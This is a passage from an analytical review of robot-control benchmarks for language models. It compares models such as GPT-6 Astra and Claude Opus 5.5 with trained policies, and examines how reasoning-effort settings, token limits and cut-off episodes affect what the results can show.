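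All three models used the same software to turn replies into movements, so the software can't by itself account for Astra's lead. The lead is good evidence that Astra has some ability the other two lack. It is also a reason not to treat Astra's results as typical of language models.

Zhang and colleagues then compared Astra with the 40 trained policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard as of September 10, 2026, and Astra ranked above all of them. The best of these policies, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34 percent. RoboDojo's average weights five task categories equally, and Astra and DM0.5 had very different results in those categories.

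| RoboDojo category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open (follow an open-ended request) | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's first place depends on the Open category. Without it, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7 percent to 20.4. Astra had a higher progress score than DM0.5 on 22 tasks and a lower one on 19, and they tied on one. Astra's average lead is 5.8 points per task, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 17 if the 42 tasks are treated as a sample of possible tasks. So Astra beat DM0.5 on this benchmark, but the result doesn't show that it would win on 42 other tasks.

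Astra and the trained policies differed sharply on some tasks. Astra solved an equation with blocks or similar objects in 40 percent of episodes and pushed a T-shaped piece into place in 60 percent, while no trained policy exceeded 1 percent on either. But Astra built a tower in only 2 percent of episodes, compared with 79 percent for the best trained policy. It never succeeded at a mahjong task that one policy completed 90 percent of the time. In one episode it correctly chose the tile that matched its opponent's play but couldn't finish moving it.

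The comparison with trained policies is also less controlled than the one with GPT-5.5. All three language models received a "task recipe" from RoboDojo's wiki, which described the task and how each stage was scored, but nobody reran the trained policies with the same text. For picking up an object, the recipe specified a lift of at least 10 centimetres. Astra evidently used this, because in one episode it wrote that it would lift a pair of scissors more than 10 centimetres.

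We don't know how much the recipes helped. At least some of the trained policies also had help, because they had trained on RoboDojo's tasks and could have learned such requirements from demonstrations. Running Astra without the recipes would show how much of its 3-point lead over DM0.5 depends on them. The recipes probably don't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, since both models had the same ones.

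### How the ranking changed by November

The September ranking went out of date quickly. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, combined results from four benchmarks, including RoboDojo and LIBERO, to rank 44 policies on one scale. They used chess-style Elo ratings, in which the odds that a policy succeeds at a task depend on the difference between the policy's rating and the task's. A policy tested on two benchmarks helps put their tasks on the same scale. To check the method, they hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from the others. The predicted mean score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 for guessing the average of the other policies.

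Astra ranks sixth on this scale. The five policies above it are all trained and were released in September or October 2026. The best of them, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, is 125 points ahead, which means its odds of success on a given task are about twice Astra's. Its mean progress score on RoboDojo is 42 percent, compared with Astra's 29.

Language models have also improved. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 percent on RoboDojo by the same measure. Anthropic hadn't published its results for each task, so Yang and colleagues left it out of their ranking, and nobody outside the company can check whether it shares Astra's weakness at precise work. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in the company's own index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

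A single rating describes language models poorly. The three that Yang and colleagues included scored 12 points higher on RoboDojo's Open tasks than expected from their overall ratings and 4 points higher on memory, but 7 points lower on precision and 9 points lower on long tasks. For the trained policies, these deviations were all under one point. Three models on one benchmark are weak evidence, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But if language models are good at different things from trained policies, their place in a combined ranking will depend heavily on which tasks the benchmarks contain.

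### Four models on RoboColiseum

Huang and colleagues compared four language models on the same cases using their Agent2Act harness. The table gives the models' partial-credit scores out of 100, along with those of two trained policies from RoboColiseum's leaderboard. The overall score is the average of the four tracks.

| Model | Overall | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
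|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (trained policy) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| DM0.5 (trained policy) | 70.8 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium effort | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

Opus leads Astra by 0.0029 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 1, which amounts to a tie. Huang and colleagues ran each case only once, and a change of 0.12 in the score for one of the ten manipulation tasks would be enough to reverse the order. *RoboColiseum* (2026), which describes the benchmark and a later round of results, similarly concludes that a 0.02-point gap between these two models at whole-body control doesn't establish a reliable difference without matched repeats.

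Although Opus and Astra tied, they appear to differ on individual tasks. Within general manipulation, Opus scored 0.60 at holding a pot and Astra 0.41, while Astra scored 0.86 at opening a door and Opus 0.68. GPT-6.1 Sol's robustness score of 70.4 is even less informative. Sol scored between 0.80 and 0.86 under four kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera or different lighting, but only 0.18 when the images were noisy, partly blocked or missing, which matters to anyone using a cheap camera.

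Gemini 4 Argon's last place is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues ran it at medium effort and the other three models at high. They chose medium because Argon's replies at high effort were too slow for a large evaluation. Argon was 4 points behind Sol, and more reasoning might or might not have closed the gap. RoboQuest has the opposite imbalance, since Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and the other five models at medium. Both sets of scores therefore compare combinations of model and effort setting.

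All four language models scored below every listed trained policy on general manipulation, with scores of 39 to 47 against 63 to 66. Three of the four beat all of those policies at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. DM0.5 was also tested on RoboDojo, and on both benchmarks it scored below Astra overall but well above it on tasks where the difficulty was physical. Two teams found this same pattern using different tasks and harnesses, which is stronger evidence than either ranking alone.

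Even so, the split may not last. In the later round of RoboColiseum, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.0 on precision, while the highest-scoring trained policy scored 4.6. The trained policies in that round included π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 but not the leaders from the first round, so better-trained policies might have scored much higher.

Results for individual tasks are less reliable than the overall average because each task has few episodes. On *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following and generalization, Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 episodes, which were spread over 48 scenes with only five episodes in each. In one scene, where the robot moves a cup onto a pad, Astra succeeded four times and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra once. This is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at the task. If two equally good models run five episodes each and succeed five times in total, the successes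 will be split at least this unevenly about a fifth of the time. A tester who compares the models on all 48 scenes is therefore bound to find a few such gaps.

### Progress between generations

Embody tests the longest series of models from one company. Its composite score rises from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a normalized average over every robot and task in the suite except walking with a pretrained gait. Most of its components use 35 episodes each, far too few to compare models reliably on any one of them, but an increase this large over so many tests is unlikely to be luck.

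Mythos Preview's composite score of 0.389 is an average over tests that measure quite different things, such as writing a balancing program and supervising a VLA, so it depends on how many of each the suite contains. It isn't a success rate and doesn't mean that the model completes 39 percent of tasks. Mythos Preview completed 5.5 percent of the LIBERO tasks under direct control and never got the humanoid to stand up.

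Berman and colleagues also gave older Claude models a fixed reasoning budget but let newer ones adjust how much they reasoned. The increase therefore can't be attributed to the models alone, although reasoning made little difference in most of the Embody tests.

In the separate navigation tests, scores jumped between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, plateaued through Opus 4.7, and jumped again with Mythos Preview. Part of the plateau comes from averaging, because Opus 4.7 improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

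Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two model generations more cleanly in *LEAF*, a benchmark of 40 tasks. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Sol in the same software, at high effort, on the same 120 instances of those tasks. Each task contains a trap that defeats the obvious approach, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on the first attempt in 7.5 percent of instances and GPT-6.1-Sol in 47.5 percent.

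The top results in LEAF's ranking are too close to separate. Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50 percent of cases, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol in 47.5 percent each, a difference of three cases out of 120. Opus ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so even a larger gap might have come partly from the software. Four trained policies, fine-tuned on successful recordings of the same tasks, did much worse, succeeding in at most 16 percent of attempts on 31 new instances. This is the reverse of the result on general manipulation in RoboColiseum, probably because success in LEAF depends on working out why something failed, which policies don't learn from copying successful movements.

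Overall, newer and stronger models do better with the same interface, but none of the best ones is consistently ahead. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the early results need replication.

### What a low score can't show

A shared harness gives every model the same images, commands, advice and limits. If the reasoning settings also match, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the models, so it is good evidence about which model does better in that harness.

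The same model might not win in another harness, because a change that helps one model can hurt another. In Embody, replacing the forward camera with one behind the robot helped one Claude model and hurt another. A lead as large as Astra's over GPT-5.5 would probably hold in most other harnesses, but Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 on LIBERO-10 might not.

Claims about what a model can't do are harder to support than claims about what it can. A success shows that the model can do the task with the help it had, but a failure may be due to the model, small images, a clumsy command format or missing information. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. Mythos Preview scored 6 percent with a robot arm without the distance-reading cursor and 32 percent with it. That rise is too large to put down to chance, so the 6 percent badly understated what the model could do with the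 arm, although the 32 percent reflects the model and the cursor together.

To find out why models failed, Xie and colleagues told them the hidden cause of a trap. Most of the errors made by Astra and Opus 5.5 then disappeared. Those two could evidently carry out the right movements once they knew what was wrong, so their low scores on the harder traps reflected poor diagnosis. The weaker models also had trouble with the movements.

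For the same reason, Luna's 100 failures show only that its success rate on LIBERO-10 is below about 4 percent in this harness at high effort. Luna might do better with larger images, a depth reading or permission to write its own code, and more failures in the original harness could not rule that out.

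## Setting the reasoning budget so that only thinking changes

The comparisons above held the harness fixed and changed the model. A tester can also keep the model and change how much it thinks, using a single setting in the request. But that setting often changes other things too, and sometimes it barely changes thinking at all.

### Limits, levels and adaptive thinking

A reasoning budget can be a token limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, accepts a limit of 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens, though Google warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the limit.

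Most current models take a named effort level instead. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and some of its models accept only part of it. Claude models have up to five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" on its documentation page for the setting, *Effort*. At a lower level, Claude still thinks about a hard problem, but for less time.

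With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. This usually comes with an effort level, which makes the model more or less inclined to think. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may skip thinking on simple requests at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at max. However, according to Anthropic's page on effort, Claude can skip thinking at any level when a request only involves processing a tool result. Most requests in a robot episode are roughly like this, because the model has just moved the arm and is looking at the result. A model set to "high" may therefore make some moves without thinking, and testers can count these only by checking the logs.

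### What "high" means

Each company decides what its level names mean. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an internal effort scale on which the public levels "low", "high" and "max" correspond to 50, 75 and 100, so "high" is the middle setting. On Google's Gemini 3 models, "high" is the top setting, while many Claude models have two levels above it.

The same level name can also mean different things across one company's models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises users to test all the levels again when they change models. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium, so a tester who compares them without setting the effort is comparing different levels.

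A company that passes requests on to the model's provider can change the setting again. Berman and colleagues reached the GPT and Gemini models in Embody through one such company, OpenRouter. For models that accept only a token limit, OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* gives "high" as about 80 percent of the request's output limit, "medium" as 50 percent and "low" as 20 percent. "High" would therefore allow about 8,000 tokens of thinking with an output limit of 10,000, and about 40,000 with a limit of 50,000. On Gemini 3 models, the standard conversion at Vercel, a similar service, sends "low" as low and every other level as high, so a comparison of medium with high would test the same setting twice.

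*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that providers disclose only part of how their effort settings work. Outsiders therefore can't match one provider's levels to another's from published descriptions, and have to measure what each level does.

### Tokens actually used

A budget limits thinking only if the model would otherwise exceed it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request, and labelled the settings "high" and "low". Opus used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one. The researchers therefore treated the two sets of runs as repeated samples of the same model. Without the token counts, a reader could easily have mistaken the runs for evidence that reasoning doesn't matter in robotics.

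*ReasonLab* (2026) found the same thing with multiple-choice questions. At medium effort, models used only 7 to 20 percent of the thinking tokens they were allowed. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by at most about 2 points, while turning reasoning on improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost 13 points.

A tight limit changes behaviour more in some models than in others. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), average response length ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens across six models with no effective limit. A cap of 8,000 would have little effect on the most concise model but would cut off much of the wordiest model's reasoning. Giving every model the same cap therefore favours models that reason briefly.

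Testers therefore have to log how many tokens the model used. This used to be difficult. In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that some providers counted only a summary of the reasoning and others reported more reasoning tokens than the whole response contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report the number of thinking tokens with each response. Testers should use that number instead of counting the visible text, which may be only a summary.

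The effort level needs logging too. In the robotics study with the two Opus budgets, it was a second setting in the coding software, Claude Code, and depended on the machine. Where it was logged, it was usually extra-high, but 13 percent of one group of Opus sessions ran at high, all on the same day. The remote machines, which ran most of the sessions in two of the experiments, didn't log it.

### Thinking per call and per episode

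A robot episode contains many calls to the model, so the total amount of thinking is:

thinking tokens per episode = number of calls × average thinking tokens per call

A higher effort level can increase how much an agent writes per turn, and sometimes also how many turns it takes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports both effects in software agents. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, agents wrote more per turn at higher effort levels but took about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, they also took more turns.

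Thinking longer before a grasp might help the model judge where the can is. Making more calls gives it more pictures and more chances to correct a bad grasp, even if each decision is no better than before. Changing Claude's effort setting probably affects both, since lower effort also leads it to make fewer tool calls and combine operations, according to Anthropic's documentation. On a robot arm controlled through tool calls, this could mean fewer and longer moves.

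In the LIBERO-10 study, GPT-6 Astra's average number of calls per episode barely changed with reasoning effort, but its calls on some individual tasks changed considerably. It averaged about 48 calls per episode at low and medium effort and 49 at high, while the average cost of a call rose from 9.6 to 14.4 cents. Espinola and colleagues conclude that the extra cost came mainly from more expensive calls. Between low and high effort, Astra's calls fell from 509 to 462 on the task with two moka pots, where it succeeded more often and so finished sooner. They rose from 322 to 481 on the task of putting a book into a caddy, where it evidently kept trying for longer at high effort, although it never succeeded at either level.

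Retries and parallel samples also add thinking. Five attempts at low effort may use as many tokens as one at high effort, but they give the model five chances to succeed by luck. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work for a single reply, independently of the effort level, so testers should keep it fixed. A harness can also add a separate planning call. When Wu and colleagues tried this, it took longer and didn't improve performance, though longer thinking before each move might have a different effect.

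Models also differ in whether they can use their earlier reasoning. By default, GPT-5.6 models receive any available reasoning from previous turns, while older OpenAI models don't. If the harness passes this reasoning back, a model may need to think less on later turns because it has already worked out a plan.

### When something else changes

Embody's comparison of reasoning settings has several of these problems. Berman and colleagues mixed adaptive and fixed budgets across Claude generations, and they ran the other companies' models at the equivalent of "high". Some models had no setting that turned reasoning off, so they ran at the closest one available. For these models, the baseline "without reasoning" included some reasoning, which makes the benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is.

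The navigation tests compared no reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens, adaptive thinking at low effort and adaptive thinking at max. These settings can't all be ranked by amount of thinking, because a model with a 20,000-token budget might use more or fewer tokens than one at adaptive low, and the published results don't include token counts. The results are still useful for choosing among the four settings, but they can't show how performance changes with the amount of thinking.

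The LIBERO-10 study is much better controlled, since it uses the same level names and starting arrangements throughout. Its main problem is that a limit or an error cut some episodes short. The table shows how many for three of the models.

| Model and effort | Succeeded | Cut off | Success rate if every cut-off episode had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 34 of 100 | 38 | 72% |
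| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 38 | 50 | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 43 | 41 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 28 | 0 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 38 | 0 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 44 | 3 | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 0 | 21 | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 0 | 43 | 43% |

The last column is an extreme case, since many of those episodes would surely have failed anyway, but it shows that the limits could easily have changed the order of Argon's three levels. They hardly affected Astra's. Leaving out the cut-off episodes doesn't solve this, because they were probably harder than average and weren't the same ones at each level. Argon's success rate would then be 55 percent at low effort, 76 at medium and 73 at high, so medium would overtake high.

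It also matters which limit ended an episode, but the published totals combine episodes that ended for different reasons. Argon's ten medium-effort attempts to put a mug in a microwave used 247 calls in total, so at most three can have reached the 80-call limit. The others must have ended for another reason, such as the model giving up or the provider returning an error, and these causes have very different implications for how much thinking helps.

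A provider's output limit is especially troublesome because it tends to affect only the higher effort levels. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash used between 30,000 and 61,000 thinking tokens on a single call at high effort and reached its 64,000-token output limit before it finished answering. Such a failure shows that the setting doesn't work for the task, but not whether the extra thinking led to a worse decision.

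Cut-offs also distort the token counts. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) compared versions of models that reason at different lengths. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 78 to 100 percent of the unmodified models' responses, and average thinking length differed between versions by at most 2.4 percent. Larger limits revealed bigger differences.

The number of calls can change greatly with effort. GPT-6 Luna made 852 calls in 100 episodes at low effort, 6,745 at medium and 7,401 at high. From low to medium, the number of calls and the cost per call each rose about eightfold. Luna failed every episode, so this didn't lead to a wrong conclusion. If it had started to succeed at medium effort, it would have been unclear whether the reason was better thinking or giving up later.

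The LIBERO-10 prompt requires the model to explain every move in a note, which adds some reasoning at every thinking level. Even a model with its thinking turned off would have to write these notes, so they could shrink the measured effect of thinking. The tool definition lists the target position before the note. If the model fills them in that order, the note can't help with the current move, but it stays in the record and can help with later ones.

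Astra did no better or worse when Du and colleagues made it state its aims. But Astra always does some reasoning, so written notes might matter more to a model with thinking turned off. Even when notes aren't required, turning thinking off may not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still include reasoning-like text in its answer when its thinking budget is zero.

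### A better experiment

An experiment meant to isolate thinking could work as follows:

1. Choose one version of one model, and connect to its provider directly. Keep the prompt, images, tools and required notes the same throughout, and set the effort level explicitly in every request.
2. Test at least four levels, including one with thinking off if the model allows it. GPT-6 Astra doesn't, but Claude Opus 5 does at high effort and below.
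3. Run a small pilot at every level and raise the limits until they end almost no episodes. Then use the same limits at all levels. If the prompt mentions a limit, as the LIBERO-10 prompt does, change the number there too.
4. Run every level from the same starting states several times, in random order. If the provider changes something during the experiment, the change won't then affect just one level.
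5. For every call, log the thinking tokens, other output tokens, input tokens, time, cost and reason for stopping. For every episode, log the number of calls and which limit, if any, ended it.
6. Plot the success rate at each level against the average number of thinking tokens per episode, and show thinking per call and the number of calls beside it.

Opus 5 allows an even cleaner test of whether thinking helps at all, because the tester can turn off thinking and leave the effort level at high. Lowering the effort level from high to low would also affect Claude's text and tool calls.

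A test needs at least four reasoning levels because the benefit of more reasoning probably doesn't grow steadily. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained most between low and middle effort on reasoning and software tasks, and ReasonLab's largest gain came from turning reasoning on. With only two levels, a tester couldn't distinguish steady improvement from a quick gain followed by a plateau.

The pilot is worth running because improvements that come from having enough tokens to finish an answer can be mistaken for a benefit of thinking. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse, because the model could finish answers that had been cut off. In a separate test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed almost nothing. A robot experiment still needs a final limit because some models may keep making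 calls indefinitely, and the results should include how often runs at each reasoning level reached that limit.

On LIBERO-10, testing four reasoning levels with three runs from each of the same 100 starting states would take 1,200 episodes per model, compared with 300 in the original study. That is a lot of episodes, but testing one model this way would tell us more about reasoning than running four models once at each level.

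The plot should compare reasoning budget levels, because the tester controls those. Comparing individual episodes by tokens used would be misleading, since a model thinks longer when an episode is going badly. Episodes that used more tokens could fail more often even if the extra thinking helped in every one of them.

### What to hold constant

If only the effort setting changes and the limits are loose, the experiment measures the effect of turning effort up, including any change in persistence. Users often want to know this. Other questions require holding something else constant.

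| Held constant | Question |
|---|---|
| Calls | Does thinking longer lead to a better next move? |
| Tokens | Is a given amount of thinking more useful in a few long calls, or spread over more calls or attempts? |
| Dollars | Which setting completes the most tasks for the money? |
| Clock time | Which setting works best when the robot or its surroundings can't wait? |

Giving every effort level the same cap on calls doesn't make them use the same number of calls, as Luna's results show. Selecting episodes that happened to have the same number of calls would be worse, because success ends an episode early. A better method is to save the simulator's state at many points, ask the model for one move from each state at every effort level, and score the moves. This measures the quality of single decisions, though it misses any benefits of planning that appear only several moves later.

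A comparison at equal tokens has to specify which tokens are equal. Because the LIBERO-10 harness resends the record with every call, many short calls can use far more input tokens than a few long ones, even if the thinking tokens are equal. Comparing models from different companies adds another problem, because they divide text into tokens differently. The researchers who ran the guessing game planned to run each company's model at its own highest effort setting. They treated the number of tokens used as an outcome and didn't try to match it across companies.

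Setting a reasoning budget in clock time requires a real robot or a simulator that keeps running while the model thinks. Berman and colleagues used a paused simulator for legged robots, which can't be used to measure how long a model can think while the robot is falling.

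## What experiments with reasoning budgets have found

Two experiments provide most of the evidence on whether thinking longer helps a language model control a robot, and their results seem to conflict. Embody, published by Berman and colleagues in July 2026, found that reasoning had little effect on most results. Three months later, the LIBERO-10 study by Espinola and colleagues found that four of six models succeeded more often at high effort than at low. Two of those gains, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are too large to attribute to chance.

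### Early comparisons of model types

Some of the first evidence came from comparing different models rather than different reasoning budgets. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PARTNR, a benchmark in which two simulated robots do household tasks together. The models received text instead of images and chose from ready-made skills such as "navigate" and "pick". Across four set-ups, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, completed 86 to 92 percent of episodes, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, completed 82 to 88 percent. The gaps, all in o3-mini's favour, were 7, 1, 1 and 6 percentage points.

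Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better at such tasks. That may be true, but the comparison can't show that thinking caused o3-mini's lead, because the two models also had different training and o3-mini might have been ahead without thinking. A third model in the study, DeepSeek-Llama-70B, is a Llama model with extra training to reason like DeepSeek's R1. It completed 70 to 84 percent of episodes, while the ordinary Llama 3 70B completed 82 to 84 percent. Li and colleagues set this result aside because they consider the model a poor stand-in for leading reasoning models. They are probably right, but then o3-mini's lead could also come from something other than its reasoning. To learn about budgets, they would have had to run o3-mini at several effort levels.

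*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced two models, a VLA and a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes the reasoning model as the first thinking model optimized for reasoning about the physical world, and says it achieved state-of-the-art benchmark results. The same caution applies here, because a lead over other models doesn't show how much of it came from thinking and how much from the specialised training.

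*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, then varied the reasoning model's token budget. In workshops, 226 engineering students wrote instructions for a robot that had to visit checkpoints on a grid without hitting obstacles. On the easiest task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which doesn't reason, turned 22 percent of the instructions into valid plans, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does reason, turned 51.5 percent into valid plans. Dicke then reran Gemini 2.5 Pro with budgets of 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 thinking tokens. These budgets worked as soft limits, and the model sometimes used more than 15,000 tokens, so Dicke grouped the plans by the number of tokens actually used.

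On the hardest task, plans that took more tokens were often worse. When students had spelled out the route, plans that took fewer than 10,000 tokens succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those that took over 15,000. When students had stated only the goal, plans that took 10,000 to 15,000 tokens did best, succeeding 40 percent of the time. Dicke also counted phrases such as "I made a mistake" in the model's reasoning. On this task, plans whose reasoning had no such phrases succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those with three.

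Dicke suggests that the model may overanalyse hard problems or get stuck in unproductive loops. But a model that is already stuck will also think longer and admit more mistakes. Dicke acknowledges this for the phrases that admit mistakes.

### Embody's mostly flat results

Berman and colleagues compared reasoning settings under several control interfaces. When models wrote programs to balance a pendulum or control a simulated one-legged hopper, newer models did worse with a high reasoning budget, while older models did about the same. When they wrote programs for legged robots, only GPT-5.4 did significantly better with more reasoning.

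On the robot arm, reasoning made no major difference to any Claude model's performance, whether the model controlled the arm directly or supervised the VLA. Reasoning did significantly affect Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4. Across the models as a whole, Berman and colleagues thought extra reasoning seemed to hurt performance.

The navigation tests compared more settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 with no reasoning, with a 20,000-token budget and with adaptive thinking at max effort. Opus 4.7's scores varied by 4 points. Almost every model that supported adaptive thinking scored lowest when it was set to low effort, lower even than with no reasoning. Only Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher with more reasoning, rising from 40.2 with adaptive thinking at low effort to 54.1 at max.

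Mythos Preview gained 14 points going from adaptive low to max effort, more than it gained from its best visual aid, the camera behind the robot. But the gain is large partly because nearly every model did badly on adaptive low. Mythos Preview already scored 49 with a 20,000-token budget, and max effort added about 5 points to that.

Each navigation score comes from about 100 trials. If each trial were scored pass or fail, a 14-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.05. Partial credit makes the scores less noisy, so the evidence is probably somewhat stronger. But Mythos Preview stands out partly because it had the largest spread of several models, and one model would have the largest spread even if the differences were all due to chance.

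The flat results are also weak evidence that thinking has no effect. With 35 pass-or-fail trials per setting, a test would detect a difference of about 33 percentage points four times out of five, but would often miss smaller ones. The direct-control tests on the arm had 200 episodes but very few successes. If thinking doubled a model's success rate from 2.5 to 5 percent, the p-value would be about 0.19. Embody's results therefore make it unlikely that thinking turned these models into good robot controllers, but they don't rule out smaller benefits.

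### LIBERO-10's gains

The table gives the results from Espinola and colleagues, with 100 episodes behind each success rate. The p-values come from an unpaired test.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Change from low to high, in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 38% | 44% | +16 (3 to 29) | 0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 38% | 43% | +9 (−4 to 22) | 0.19 |
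| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 30% | 33% | +9 (−3 to 21) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 18% | 33% | +24 (13 to 35) | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 12% | 6% | −4 (−11 to 3) | 0.30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

Only Astra and Opus 5.5 have significant gains by this test. Astra's gain would no longer be significant after a Holm correction for the five models that ever succeeded, because its p-value, the second smallest, is slightly above the required 0.0125.

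However, every effort level used the same starting arrangements, so a matched test such as McNemar's is more appropriate. The totals for each task limit how often high effort could have failed where low effort succeeded. In the case least favorable to Astra, high effort succeeded on 23 arrangements where low effort failed, and failed on 7 where low effort succeeded. This gives a p-value of 0.005, which is significant even with the correction.

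The same calculation doesn't show whether the other two gains are statistically significant. The p-value is between 0.004 and 0.06 for Argon and between 0.02 and 0.14 for Sol, depending on which arrangements the successes came from. The results of individual episodes would settle the question for Sol, but not for Argon, because limits and errors cut off so many of its episodes.

Opus 5's fall could easily be chance. The drop from its best level, medium, to high has a p-value of at least 0.07 however the successes at the two levels matched up, and the evidence is weaker than that suggests because this pair was picked for looking worst. The safest reading is that Opus 5 got no clear benefit from more reasoning. Luna's zeros are even less informative, since they can't rule out a small gain.

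The study can't show where the benefit levels off. Astra gained 10 points from low to medium effort and 6 from medium to high, but neither gain is significant by itself. Opus 5.5 gained more from the second increase in effort than from the first, so its score may still improve beyond high effort.

### The tasks that gained

The next table adds up the successes of the five models other than Luna. Each figure is out of 50 episodes.

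| LIBERO-10 task | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and butter in the basket | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Soup and tomato sauce in the basket | 30 | 32 | 37 |
| Soup and cream cheese in the basket | 26 | 31 | 33 |
| Stove on, moka pot on it | 11 | 21 | 27 |
| Both moka pots on the stove | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Bowl in the drawer, drawer closed | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Book in the back of the caddy | 2 | 6 | 4 |
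| Mug in the microwave, door closed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug on the plate, pudding to its right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two mugs on the correct plates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking longer made models more reliable at tasks that some of them could already do, but barely helped with the rest. High effort produced 54 more successes than low effort, and 49 of them came from the first five tasks. On the other five, the models succeeded in 4 of 250 episodes at low effort, 13 at medium and 9 at high.

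The models improved on different tasks. All 24 of Opus 5.5's extra successes came from the three basket tasks and from putting one moka pot on the stove. Astra could already do the basket tasks most of the time at low effort, and 10 of its 16 extra successes came from the two moka pot tasks. Sol never succeeded at either moka pot task at low effort but succeeded four times at each at high effort. Argon already succeeded in 27 of 30 basket episodes at low effort, so it had almost no room to improve there. Its nine extra successes were spread over six tasks.

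To predict whether thinking would help on other tasks, we can treat each task as one unit, as in the earlier comparison of Astra with Opus 5.5. With thinking, Astra improved on six tasks and got worse on none (p = 0.03), while Opus 5.5 improved on four and got worse on none (p = 0.125). Opus 5.5's gain on LIBERO-10 is larger and more certain, but the evidence that thinking would help with household tasks in general is weaker for Opus 5.5 than for Astra.

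### Other tests with recent models

In a second experiment, Opus 5.5 did much better with more reasoning effort. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it direct a trained policy on 30 simulated tasks. Opus found the object, moved the gripper to 8 to 12 centimetres above the grasp point, and handed over to the policy for the contact. It then checked the result in new images. The system succeeded in 80.3 percent of 300 episodes at low effort, 98.7 percent at high and 99.0 percent at max.

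Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut failures from 59 to 4, a drop too large to be chance. Raising it from high to max prevented only one more failure, but only four remained, so this result gives little evidence about whether max effort would help on harder tasks.

Before the evaluation, Opus explored the tasks at each effort level and wrote notes, which it then used throughout. Low effort may therefore have led to poor notes, poor decisions during the episodes, or both. Fang and colleagues could separate these effects by giving the low-effort model the high-effort model's notes.

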